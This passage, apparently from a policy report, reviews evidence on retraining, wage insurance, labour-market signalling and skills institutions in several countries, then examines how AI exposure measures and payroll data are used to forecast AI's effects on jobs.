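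Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above the age limit for wage insurance with otherwise very similar workers just below it. According to Equitable Growth, wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, then the effect faded to zero. Total earnings over four years were $18,000 higher. The government also got back more than it spent, because people who return to work sooner pay taxes and stop drawing benefits.

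That is a better return than almost any evaluation of retraining has found, although it comes from a single programme for older workers displaced by trade. Younger workers have more years to use a new skill, so training could still suit them better. An international review of employment programmes, summarised by CBS News, found that training had smaller effects for older workers, and this is another reason to offer them wage insurance instead.

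Help with finding a job is cheaper than training. It can be as simple as a meeting in which an adviser reviews a claimant's job search and suggests vacancies. Researchers have run randomised trials of such help since the 1980s. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) lists several in New Jersey, Florida and Washington, DC. J-PAL's *Reducing search barriers for job seekers* concludes that these programmes often improve employment. Nevada's version is one of the few workforce programmes that Straight Talk on Evidence credits with large, lasting earnings gains, and counselling was also the part of WIA that worked.

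Job-search help is a sensible first step for someone whose skills are still in demand. It will help a translator less if few employers anywhere are hiring translators. The international review found that training tends to work better than job-search help for the long-term unemployed, so an employment office could start with job-search help and offer training to anyone still unemployed some months later.

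### Whether better programmes would be enough

Jacobs thinks governments should assume that public retraining won't help much with AI until someone shows otherwise. Many workers can't afford months without pay, and older ones may see little point in starting again. Training providers also have to predict which jobs will be in demand, and have often moved people from one occupation at risk of automation to another. Manpower planners had the same difficulty over longer periods. A provider running six-month courses can correct a mistake much sooner than a university, but each trainee can retrain only so many times.

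Leibenluft accepts most of this record but draws a different conclusion. In his view, TAA shows what happens when a government makes help slow, narrow and hard to get, and the better studies suggest that the people who got it benefited. He would start before the layoff, pay people properly while they train, and use the sectoral model where employers are hiring. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* followed in November 2026 and argued that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for waiting.

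Roodman and Massenkoff doubt that any existing programme could noticeably reduce persistently high unemployment. But they want governments to choose a leading programme now, expand it quickly for a specific group of workers and measure the results. This is the most useful proposal of the three, because small trials can't show whether the large gains would continue when a programme expands. If the gains disappeared, the government would find out before millions of people depended on the programme.

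A more serious objection is that there may not be enough good jobs to retrain for. In that case, courses can change who gets the jobs, but not how many there are. The international review found that employment programmes were more likely to show positive effects in recessions, which is somewhat reassuring. One likely reason is that people give up less pay by studying when work is scarce, and finish when employers are hiring again. Hiring would not recover in this way if AI permanently lowered the demand for workers.

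Wage insurance wouldn't help in that case either, because it pays nothing to someone who can't find a job. The 1966 commission wanted the government to employ people whom growth had left behind. Subsidised public jobs have a poor record as a route to other work, and the international review found their effects to be negligible or even negative. But the commission proposed them for people who had no other work to go to.

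## Institutions that adjust training as conditions change

Economists who had given up on ten-year forecasts still had to advise governments on which courses to fund. In the early 1990s the World Bank settled on labour market signalling, which means using current wages, vacancies, unemployment and graduates' outcomes to guide training.

*Labour market signals & indicators* (Gray, Warrender and colleagues, 1996), a study for Britain's aid ministry, recounts that the World Bank had spent three decades telling countries to do manpower planning before they could get aid for training. In 1985 George Psacharopoulos and Maureen Woodhall found that most requests for the Bank's education loans still relied on manpower requirements. The Bank sharply reversed its position in 1991, when it rejected the method in a policy paper.

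### How signalling works

Van Adams, Middleton and Ziderman (1992), in *Manpower planning in a market economy with labor market signals*, set out the new approach for the Bank. They wanted to keep manpower planners but turn them into analysts of the labour market. The analysts would give students and firms information to make their own decisions, help colleges run their courses better, look for what stops the market adjusting, and advise on how to spend public money.

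A ministry deciding whether to expand a one-year welding course can check whether welders' pay is rising faster than pay in similar trades, whether vacancies are staying open longer, and how many welders are out of work. It can then run a tracer study, which tracks past students' jobs and pay. In a reverse tracer study, it asks working welders how they learned the trade. If most learned it on the job, a bigger college course may be unnecessary.

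The ministry also compares costs. If the welding course costs £6,000 per student and raises pay by £2,000 a year, it pays for itself in three years. A £1,500 office-software course that raises pay by £300 a year takes five years. The ministry would add welding places first, but only a few at a time, because extra welders may bring welders' pay down. It would repeat the comparison after each new class has looked for work.

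A single labour-market signal can mislead. Vacancies may stay open because the pay is poor, and pay may rise because of a union agreement or government policy. SABER's *Singapore Workforce Development* (2012), a World Bank assessment, describes how Singapore pushed wages up from 1979 to drive firms away from low-skilled work. Wages rose more than planned and twice as fast as productivity, and the increases contributed to a recession in the mid-1980s. Because government policy had pushed those wages up, they were not a reliable sign of what employers needed.

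Wages can be misleading in a free market too. *Information Externalities and the Social Payoff to Academic Achievement* argues that employers reward differences in productivity only partly, or not at all. If knowing mathematics well makes a technician much more productive but the firm pays all its technicians the same, their wages will understate the value of that knowledge.

### Psacharopoulos, Moura Castro and the nuclear engineer

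Psacharopoulos made the broadest case for signals in his 1991 article, in which he also suggested that unemployment might have been lower without forecasts. He argued that labour markets constantly adjust, so a shortage may end before the planned graduates arrive, while a planner with a twenty-year forecast has little room to change plans. Green (1995) reports in *Labour Market Information Systems* that Psacharopoulos could explain the survival of manpower forecasting only by "human inertia".

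He advised planning over short periods and making small changes. He wanted planners to survey households, because surveys of firms in poor countries miss most workers. He also preferred general education to training for one job, and thought firms and private colleges should do more of the specialised training, with students or employers paying for it.

Claudio de Moura Castro responded to this advice by contrasting welders, whom a country can train once it sees a shortage, with nuclear engineers, who take ten years to train.

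Even for shorter courses, signals work more slowly than their supporters imply. If pay starts rising in 2026, a survey may show it in 2027, and a ministry may add places in autumn 2028. A one-year welding course then produces extra welders in 2029, but a four-year degree produces extra engineers in 2032. The signal therefore has to hold for three years for welders and six for engineers. In the cobweb example, six years was long enough for a shortage of engineers to become a surplus.

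A country about to build its first reactor has an additional problem, because it has no nuclear engineers whose pay could rise. But governments usually decide whether to build reactors, and construction takes years, so planners can know much more about future demand for nuclear engineers than for welders. Moura Castro's example is strong partly because nuclear engineering is one of the easier professions to forecast. Radiologists take as long to train, but the number needed is harder to forecast because it depends on technology and patients' demand, which no ministry controls.

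Martin Godfrey, another economist in the debate, proposed dividing courses by how long they take to set up and complete. Colleges could mostly plan the short ones themselves, and planners would follow a six-step procedure for the long ones. Godfrey admitted that the procedure had "a family resemblance" to manpower forecasting. Gray and colleagues thought the division too simple, and it does omit some important factors, such as whether a country can hire the specialists from abroad. But it is a better rule than using either method for every course.

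### Putting off the choice of occupation

Schools can also reduce their dependence on forecasts by letting students specialise later. An invented example shows when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A ministry has 1,000 students to prepare for two occupations. Occupation A is equally likely to need 800 or 200 of them, and occupation B will need the rest.

If the students have to choose when they enrol, the ministry might put 500 on each course. Whichever way demand turns out, 300 of them will have trained for the wrong occupation. Putting 800 on course A would give a perfect match half the time and 600 mismatches the other half, an average of 300. Any split between those two also averages 300, so calculating the split more carefully doesn't help.

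If all 1,000 students first take a common course and choose once demand is known, nobody is mismatched. This delays 1,000 students to prevent 300 mismatches, so it is worthwhile if a mismatch costs more than about 3.3 times as much as delaying one student. If the delay costs £3,000 per student, a mismatch would have to cost more than £10,000, or about four months' pay for someone earning £30,000.

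The ministry can do better still by delaying only some students. Each occupation will need at least 200 people whatever happens, so 400 students can specialise at once while 600 wait. The delay now costs 600c and still prevents all 300 mismatches, so it is worthwhile when m is more than twice c.

Waiting helps less if the signals at the end of the common course are unreliable. If they are right only four times in five, an average of 120 students will still be mismatched, so delay prevents 180 mismatches instead of 300, and m again has to be more than 3.3 times c to justify the delay. If the signals are no better than a coin toss, the ministry pays for the delay and gains nothing.

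English students usually apply to study one subject, while Scottish students have traditionally taken several before specialising. Ofer Malamud found that English graduates were more likely than Scottish graduates to work in jobs unrelated to their degree. This is consistent with students making more mistakes when they choose early, although the two systems differ in other ways. Malamud's students were also learning about their own abilities, while the students in the example are waiting for news about employers.

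### Signals that colleges could not act on

Governments were slow to follow the World Bank's change in advice. Three years after the Bank's proposal, Green could find no documented case of a country that had moved from conventional forecasts to a labour market information system.

Gray and colleagues looked for examples of signalling in Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Zimbabwe, and considered how Cambodia might start from nothing. In each of the first three countries, several ministries collected their own data, often the same data, and rarely shared it. Their figures covered groups too broad to help a college, and took so long to process that they were out of date when published. Some small firms avoided giving accurate staff numbers because they paid tax on their payrolls. Everyone recommended tracer studies, but the researchers found only a few. They found no training institution that made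 effective use of central government's information.

The best results came from instructors who visited employers and asked what had changed. Psacharopoulos had dismissed such evidence as opinion, but it reached course writers while it was still current. In Costa Rica, departments that updated their teaching this way had to do so discreetly because the changes departed from government syllabuses. Those departments needed permission to change their courses more than they needed better statistics.

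### Six institutions and their powers

Richer countries have built institutions that can act on what they learn, although these institutions differ in how much they control. The table describes six of the best known as they worked before governments began adding programmes for AI.

| Institution | How it works | How often it revises | Power over training places | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
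| Singapore's manpower council and SkillsFuture | Targets for each stream of education, plus subsidies for adults | Major reviews about every five years | Strong | Economic growth and case studies |
| Ireland's Expert Group on Future Skills Needs | Studies of industries and occupations | Yearly bulletins, with studies as needed | Advice only | Courses the government funded on its advice |
| ROA in the Netherlands | Forecasts and surveys of recent graduates | Every two years | None of its own | Checks of forecasts against outcomes |
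| Jobs and Skills Australia | List of occupations in shortage | Every year | Advice only | Too new to judge |
| Sweden's job security councils | Advice and training for people losing their jobs | Case by case | Can pay for a client's course | Share of clients who find work |
| Denmark's flexicurity | Easy dismissal, generous benefits, and help with training and finding work | Lists of occupations with openings, twice a year | Decides which short courses jobless people can take | Trials of help for the unemployed |

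### Singapore kept its forecasts

Singapore, the usual example of successful skills policy, never replaced forecasting with signalling. Since 1979 a council of ministers, now called the National Manpower Council, has used forecasts to set targets for education. According to SABER, the targets fix the percentage of secondary school leavers who can enter each academic and technical stream. The government had relaxed the system somewhat since the 1990s but was still setting targets in 2010.

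Singapore did well with forecasts about as inaccurate as other countries'. Green reports that those made for 1977–81 were off by about 15% for graduates as a whole, and by 19% to 32% for engineers, doctors and other graduates. The forecast for technicians was off by only 7%, but the one for electrical and electronic technicians was off by 84%.

Part of the explanation is that the same agency worked on both jobs and skills. *How Do Nations Increase Workforce Skills* (Kuruvilla and Chua, 2000) puts the Economic Development Board at the centre of Singapore's success. The board's main work was attracting foreign companies, so it learned early what kinds of workers they would want. In the 1970s it set up training centres together with firms such as Tata and Philips. Its negotiations with foreign companies also gave it evidence of which industries would grow, something ministries elsewhere had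 to guess.

Singapore lacked this advantage in medicine. In 1993 it limited the number of places to train doctors because it expected a surplus. The medical sector then grew much faster than planned, and about 60% of the doctors it hired after 2005 were foreigners. The government expanded its medical school, opened a second one and planned a third. Despite reviews every five years, the mistake took more than a decade to correct. The United States had made the same mistake a little earlier.

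Singapore could tolerate the mistake because it could hire from abroad, and by 2010 about a third of its workforce was foreign. Foreign hiring could make up for most bad forecasts, though a large country could not use it on the same scale. Singaporeans who wanted a course the plan did not provide could also leave, and in 2008 more than 150,000 citizens were studying or working overseas.

It is hard to say how much of Singapore's success came from its training system. The economy grew very fast between 1970 and 2010, and such growth makes a skills plan look good because employers can find a use for almost anyone with training. The country is also a single city with a capable civil service and one party in power since 1959. SABER gave Singapore's system its top rating, but mainly for having the policies and institutions that the World Bank considered good practice. SABER also notes that Singapore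 often introduced programmes without regular public evaluation and kept many of its reviews inside government.

In *An assessment of the Singapore skills development system*, Kuruvilla, Erickson and Hwang (2002) judged the system successful because it could keep moving the country towards higher skills, but questioned whether it would last or work in other developing nations. Kuruvilla and Chua warned against borrowing single parts, such as the fund that pays for workers' training, because each part depended on the others.

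In 2016 Singapore split its workforce agency in two, with SkillsFuture Singapore handling training and Workforce Singapore handling employment. AsiaOne's *Skills and Workforce Development Agency to focus on 3 key areas* (2026) reports that the government merged them back into one agency on 1 July 2026.

### Ireland followed the market into a building boom

Ireland set up its Expert Group on Future Skills Needs in 1997, when foreign technology companies were hiring quickly. The group brings together officials, employers, unions and educators, and can only advise. In 1998 it warned of shortages of engineers, computing graduates and technicians, and the government paid for more college places. But students who started a four-year degree in autumn 1999 graduated in 2003, after the dot-com crash, and by then school-leavers had turned away from computing. The group was right about the shortages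 in 1998, but degrees took too long to fill them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Ireland's government adopted a faster way to adjust training. From 2011 its Springboard programme offered unemployed people free part-time college courses in fields where the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs expected jobs. Colleges had to bid for the money each year, so the government could drop a course without closing a department. Unemployment later fell from about 15% to about 5%, but the whole economy was recovering, so the fall is weak evidence of Springboard's effect.

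Irish apprenticeships are a better test of relying on market signals alone. Nobody can start one without an employer, so the number of places follows current hiring almost exactly. During the housing boom, employers took on large numbers of apprentice electricians, carpenters and plumbers. More than 8,000 people started apprenticeships in 2006, but fewer than 1,500 did in 2010. Many who started near the peak lost their jobs before they qualified. A decade later, Ireland had a severe housing shortage and too few building workers.

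A forecaster might also have missed the crash, but a planner could have kept a minimum number of apprenticeships going through the slump, knowing that Ireland would need some electricians in any economy. In the same way, the ministry in the delay example can safely train 200 people for each occupation.

### Dutch forecasts and Australian shortage lists

The Dutch research centre ROA makes forecasts about six years ahead and updates them every two years. It also surveys people about a year and a half after they leave education to see whether they found work at the right level and in their own field. ROA cannot open or close a course, but other bodies use such information when deciding whether to do so. A new degree programme needs evidence of demand to get public money. Since 2015, the education minister has also been able to stop a vocational college from offering a course with poor job prospects.

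The forecasts for detailed occupations were once off by an average of 23%, so a minister would be unwise to close a course because of ROA's figures alone. Closing a course with a poor forecast is much safer if the graduate surveys also show years of unemployment among its graduates.

*Towards European skill needs forecasting* (Zukersteinova and Strietska-Ilina, 2007) collects accounts from 14 European countries. According to its opening chapter, few countries, if any, still thought forecasts could determine the number of training places with any precision. The chapter argues that forecasts must still be useful because governments keep paying for them. That is weak evidence, since governments also paid for the forecasts of the 1960s.

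Jobs and Skills Australia, which began work in late 2022, concentrates on the present. It asks employers who have recently advertised a job whether they filled it. Filling fewer than about two-thirds of the vacancies in an occupation is strong evidence of a shortage. In 2023 the agency's shortage list included 36% of occupations, which is too many to be much use for setting priorities.

The agency's attempt to explain each shortage is more helpful. It separates occupations that lack qualified applicants from those where employers reject qualified people or cannot keep them. More training places would help in the first case, but better pay or conditions may be the answer when qualified people keep leaving. The agency also separates skills that take a long time to learn from those people can learn quickly, which is close to Moura Castro's distinction.

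It is too early to know whether Australian students or governments make better choices as a result. An agency of this kind needs years of comparable data, but the government abolished one predecessor in 2014, set up another in 2020 and replaced that one two years later.

### Sweden and Denmark concentrate on the move between jobs

Sweden's job security councils, which employers and unions run under collective agreements, help individual workers who are losing their jobs. The oldest large one, TRR, has served white-collar workers in private firms since 1974, and employers fund it with about 0.3% of their payroll. An adviser can begin helping employees when they get notice, before they become unemployed, and can suggest a job search, a short course or starting a business. TRR does not need a national forecast because it looks for openings for one person at a time.

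TRR reports that in most years between 80% and 90% of its clients find new work. Like the American placement figures, this rate has no comparison group, and the clients are mostly experienced, well-educated people in a country with high employment. The early start and steady funding are still sensible, especially compared with the months that some American workers waited for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

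In 2022 Sweden added a grant that lets people in mid-career study for up to a year on most of their previous pay, subject to a cap. So many people applied that the state student finance agency fell months behind in processing the grants. Although the councils could advise individuals quickly, some applicants' courses started before they knew whether they would get the money.

Denmark's system, often called flexicurity, has three parts. Employers can dismiss workers easily, unemployed people get up to 90% of their former pay for as long as two years, and the government requires them to look for work and helps them find or train for it. Only low earners get the full 90%, because payments are capped. Employers and unions help design short vocational courses, which colleges can change much more quickly than degrees.

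Unemployed people used to have a right to six weeks of training of their choice, but critics complained that many of the courses didn't lead to jobs. In 2015 the government limited the choice to courses for jobs with good prospects, using lists that it updates twice a year. Because the courses last only six weeks, even a six-month-old list is a reasonable guide.

Denmark also has better evidence than the other five. In a trial in two counties in 2005–06, officials gave randomly chosen unemployed people early and frequent meetings, a job-search course and, if necessary, a place on a programme. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that half of this group had left unemployment within 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the control group.

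Pieter Gautier and colleagues later compared the two counties with the rest of Denmark. Unemployed people in the trial counties who did not get the extra help were taking longer to find work than before, which suggests that those who got help had taken some of the jobs the others would have had. The team calculated that extending the programme nationwide would have left Denmark worse off, although a standard cost-benefit analysis of the trial suggested the opposite. The placement help worked for the people who received it, but it benefited the country as a whole less and may have harmed it.

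Danish unemployment roughly halved between 1993 and 2000, while the government tightened benefit rules and expanded training, but the economy was also booming. After 2008, unemployment roughly doubled under much the same system. Flexicurity can help people through unemployment, but it could not keep the number of jobs from falling in a recession.

### Training credits and fraud

Some governments have let adults choose their own training by giving them a credit to spend on courses. This removes the need for an official forecast, but training companies get paid when someone enrols, whether or not the course leads to a job, and many buyers can't judge a course in advance.

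From 2016 Singapore gave every citizen aged 25 or over S$500 to spend on approved courses. By the end of 2017 about 285,000 of the more than 2 million eligible people had used it. A small credit does not give a busy worker time to study. The wider system of training subsidies was also open to fraud. In 2017 a criminal group used nine companies to claim nearly S$40 million for training that had not taken place. Singapore had strict administration and little corruption, so other governments should expect at least as much fraud.

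England launched Individual Learning Accounts in September 2000 and closed them in November 2001, after dishonest providers had claimed for courses that people never took. Government auditors later put the cost of fraud and abuse at about £97 million. From 2022, the Netherlands offered adults up to €1,000 for a course. The money for some application rounds ran out within a day, but critics found that the scheme was paying for hobbies and poor-quality courses. The government ended it after less than two years.

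Australia lost far more through student loans. Lending for vocational diplomas rose from A$26 million in 2009 to A$2.9 billion in 2015, as some private colleges used salespeople and free laptops to sign up students who had little chance of finishing. Enrolment figures would have looked like evidence of strong demand for the courses. The government had left the choice of courses to students and colleges. It closed the scheme at the end of 2016, then took back part of that choice by limiting loans to a list of courses linked to employers' needs. It also capped the amount a student could borrow.

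## How well AI's effects on jobs can be forecast

A government that lends only for courses linked to employers' needs, as Australia began to do, must decide which courses qualify. In 2026 that choice depends heavily on how AI will affect each occupation. Most attempts to predict those effects start with an AI exposure measure, which estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

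### From a list of tasks to a score

Researchers usually take the tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. They ask people or an AI model whether AI could help with each task, then add up the answers. For a widely used 2023 measure, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes.

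The table applies this method to a hypothetical translator's job. A task scores 1 if a language model could halve the time it takes on its own, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 if it could not do so even with extra software.

| Task | Share of the job | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating routine documents | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Checking technical texts against clients' glossaries | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |
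| Interpreting at meetings | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Visiting clients | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| Exposure | | | 55% |

The translator's exposure would be 40% if Eloundou's team ignored tasks that need extra software, and 70% if it counted them in full. The team published all three versions of the measure.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, introduced in August 2026, combine five measures. Three estimate what AI could do, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. BLS ranked every occupation on each measure, took the middle rank within each type, and sorted the occupations into four groups from low to very high. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the top group has 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives. That is a quarter of the 831 occupations BLS covers.

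These groups show only how occupations compare with one another, so a job in the top group may still consist mostly of work AI can't do. The three measures of what AI could do also assume that AI is no better than it was in mid-2023. And all five measures treat tasks as separate, although one task that AI can't do may delay the rest of the job.

Measures of exposure to AI can also differ from measures of its use. According to a Brookings review, several clerical occupations rank high on how much of their work AI could do but low on how much people use it.

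### From a score to a number of jobs

Suppose an economy has 100 translators who do the job described in the table, and AI halves the time they spend on the first two tasks, which make up 70% of their work. Each translation then takes 65% as long as before. The number of translators employers need still depends on several other things.

| Assumption | Translators needed |
|---|---|
| All employers use AI, and clients want the same amount of translation | 65 |
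| Half the work goes to employers who use AI | 83 |
| All employers use AI, and lower prices bring 40% more work | 91 |
| As above, but checking the AI's output adds 10% of the original time | 105 |

The exposure score is 55% in every row, but the number of jobs falls by a third in the first row and rises in the last.

Whether employers use AI also depends on its cost. If a translator earns $50,000 a year and AI saves 35% of their time, the saving is worth $17,500 a year. An employer won't pay $20,000 a year for software and checking to get it. If translators' pay falls, the saving shrinks, and some employers will keep people they would otherwise have replaced.

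Older manpower forecasts assumed that an industry would keep needing the same mix of occupations. Reading 55% exposure as a 55% loss of jobs also assumes a fixed relationship, this time between exposure and employment. It allows for AI but still leaves out wages and prices. Such a forecast can also get the direction of change wrong, as Hinton's did for radiologists. BLS warns that its exposure categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or AI adoption.

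### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much each required dexterity, creativity and social skills. An occupation counted as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%.

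The 47% was the share of people working in those occupations. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many of them would lose their jobs, although many readers took the figure that way. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) summarises the main reply, that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Estimates that allowed for this put only 9% to 14% of jobs in OECD countries at high risk.

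US employment in the occupations near the top of the ranking has changed in very different ways. Telemarketers had a 99% probability of automation, and their number has since fallen by more than half. Cashiers had 97%, but there are still more than 3 million of them. Accountants and auditors had 94%, and their number grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024. Even the fall in telemarketers may not show that the method worked, because people also stopped answering calls from strangers and companies moved call centres abroad.

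Total American employment grew 10.9% between 2015 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology usually changes occupations gradually, citing as evidence Michael Handel's 2022 study of occupations thought to be at risk.

Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast runs until 2033, and AI may still affect accountants as the forecast predicted. But the new technology has changed which jobs look exposed. Their model gave software developers about a 4% probability of automation because it treated creative and original thinking as hard to automate. Ten years later, Eloundou's team found the highest exposure in well-paid jobs that require degrees. A student who had used the 2013 ranking to choose a safe career could well have chosen programming.

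### The Iceberg Index and the agentic exposure study

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure exposure to AI in more detail than earlier studies. It matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills of 151 million American workers in 923 occupations. It weighted the skills by wages, so the index measures the value of the work AI could do. In computing and technology, where AI use is already visible, that work was worth 2.2% of all wages. Including administrative, financial and professional work raised the figure to 11.7%.

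A skill counts if AI has performed it in at least one setting, so 11.7% is closer to a maximum than to a forecast. Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake risk, which marks the exposed places without predicting when an earthquake will happen. They say the index doesn't predict job losses or how quickly employers will adopt AI.

They also found that income, unemployment and output explained less than 5% of the variation in the index, and argued that governments therefore need it. That shows only that the index measures something different. To show that it is useful for planning, they would have to compare it with later changes in jobs. They did test whether people often move between occupations rated as similar, and reported 85% success. This is more relevant to retraining than to forecasting job losses.

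Gupta and Kumar project the risk of AI displacing workers up to 2030. They study AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Earlier measures were based on the assumption that AI would take over single tasks while a person coordinated the work. Gupta and Kumar argue that if agents also do the coordinating, an employer may replace a team of bookkeepers with a few people who check the agents' work.

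Their score for an occupation is:

Score = sum over tasks of (importance × AI capability × workflow coverage) × adoption

Importance is the task's weight in the job. Workflow coverage is how much of the task an agent could finish without handing it to a person. Adoption is the assumed spread of such agents in a region, which follows an S-shaped curve.

The study applied the formula to 236 occupations in fields such as finance, law, health care and office work. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 93.2% of these occupations reached a score of 0.35 by 2030, which the study classes as moderate risk. Its top examples, including credit analysts and judges, scored 0.43 to 0.47, far below the 0.65 threshold for high risk.

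The result depends heavily on the adoption curve. Under the study's settings, adoption in 2030 is about 91% in San Francisco and 69% in New York. An occupation whose tasks add up to 0.45 before adoption would score 0.41 in San Francisco, a moderate risk, but 0.31 in New York, a low risk, even though the work is identical.

Workflow coverage is also a rough estimate. The study lowers it when a task description contains certain words, such as "negotiate" or "diagnose". It doesn't lower it for consulting a client to solve a problem, because "consult" isn't on the list. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge this weakness. Until someone checks their scores against later employment, the 93.2% mainly reflects their assumptions about agents.

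### What has happened to young workers

Payroll records provide some of the best evidence on what has happened to jobs so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It compares occupations by their exposure to AI and workers by age.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Most of this gap came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them.

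The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 13%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the estimate to 16% in November 2025. Both figures were adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the newer, simpler measure, on which the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% in all occupations. Forecasting jobs from exposure alone would have greatly underestimated total employment and missed the difference between age groups.

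Economists have challenged the claim that AI caused the gap. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT, and blamed rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They add that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI.

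Differences in education are harder for the study to rule out as an explanation. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 19% to 6%, too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because the job market was weak for graduates in general. But AI may be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of its effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms.

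### Why national unemployment figures look calmer

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a broader disruption, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* describes its first results. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The later Brookings review found that the pace of change had still not increased.

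The Yale and ADP results can both be right. If young people in exposed occupations make up 3% of all workers, a 19% gap in their employment amounts to less than 0.6% of all jobs. The Yale team says its method could miss small effects in their early stages.

Unemployment figures also show little sign of an effect from AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this result.

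But unemployment rates don't capture graduates who wanted to be programmers and became cashiers, because they are employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, early employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and early earnings by 13%, partly because graduates went into lower-paying industries. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also found that employment fell with exposure, but only among younger workers.

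The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI doesn't appear to be driving young graduates' weak job market. There is good evidence that young people in exposed fields are having a harder time, but much weaker evidence about how much of this AI has caused. Colleges deciding how many places to offer need to know the cause, because jobs lost to high interest rates are more likely to come back than jobs lost to AI.

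### How BLS puts AI into its projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 3.5%. It assumes full employment in the final year, so the total number of jobs depends mainly on how many people will want to work, and the projection can't show mass unemployment from AI.

BLS also assumes that productivity will grow as it has in the past. If AI raised productivity at the same rate in every industry, BLS's employment projections would not change, because output in its model would rise instead. In the earlier engineer example, higher productivity cut jobs because output was fixed. AI would change the BLS projections if it raised productivity more in some industries than in others, but BLS says it has no data to estimate those differences.

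Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) therefore adjust the figures for particular occupations only when they find convincing evidence of a lasting change. They expect office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100, or 4.0%, partly because of AI. That is about 75,000 a year from a group of nearly 19 million. The bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* had already forecast fewer customer service representatives and legal secretaries by 2034. BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow 7.3%, and the number of data scientists to grow 34.6%, although many computer jobs are highly exposed to AI. AI also creates demand for electricity and data centres, and BLS expects computing infrastructure and related services to add 120,400 jobs.

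The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past. Its projections are therefore least useful in the case that worries people most. BLS's earlier forecasts underestimated how much the mix of jobs would change, and cautious adjustments could repeat the mistake. But BLS publishes new projections every year, so it can correct them more often than a college can redesign a degree.

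### How much AI can change during one degree

AI's abilities can change a great deal while a student is at college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024.

A student who began a four-year computer science degree in autumn 2023 was still in the second year at the end of 2024. If a planner had assumed that AI could solve 4.4% of such problems when deciding how many programmers to train, that assumption would have been obsolete long before the student graduated.

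A test problem is much narrower than a job, so a score of 71.7% doesn't mean that employers will need 71.7% fewer programmers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. But that figure describes the agents of one month, so it is no safer than the test score as a basis for planning courses whose students will graduate in 2030. AI's rapid change is also a serious problem for exposure measures that describe the AI of 2023.

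### AI as a forecaster

AI might forecast jobs better than people can. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on American job advertisements in 55 sectors. The researchers gave the models the figures up to 2023 and asked them to forecast 2024 and 2025. They compared the results with a moving average, which predicted the average of the last three figures.

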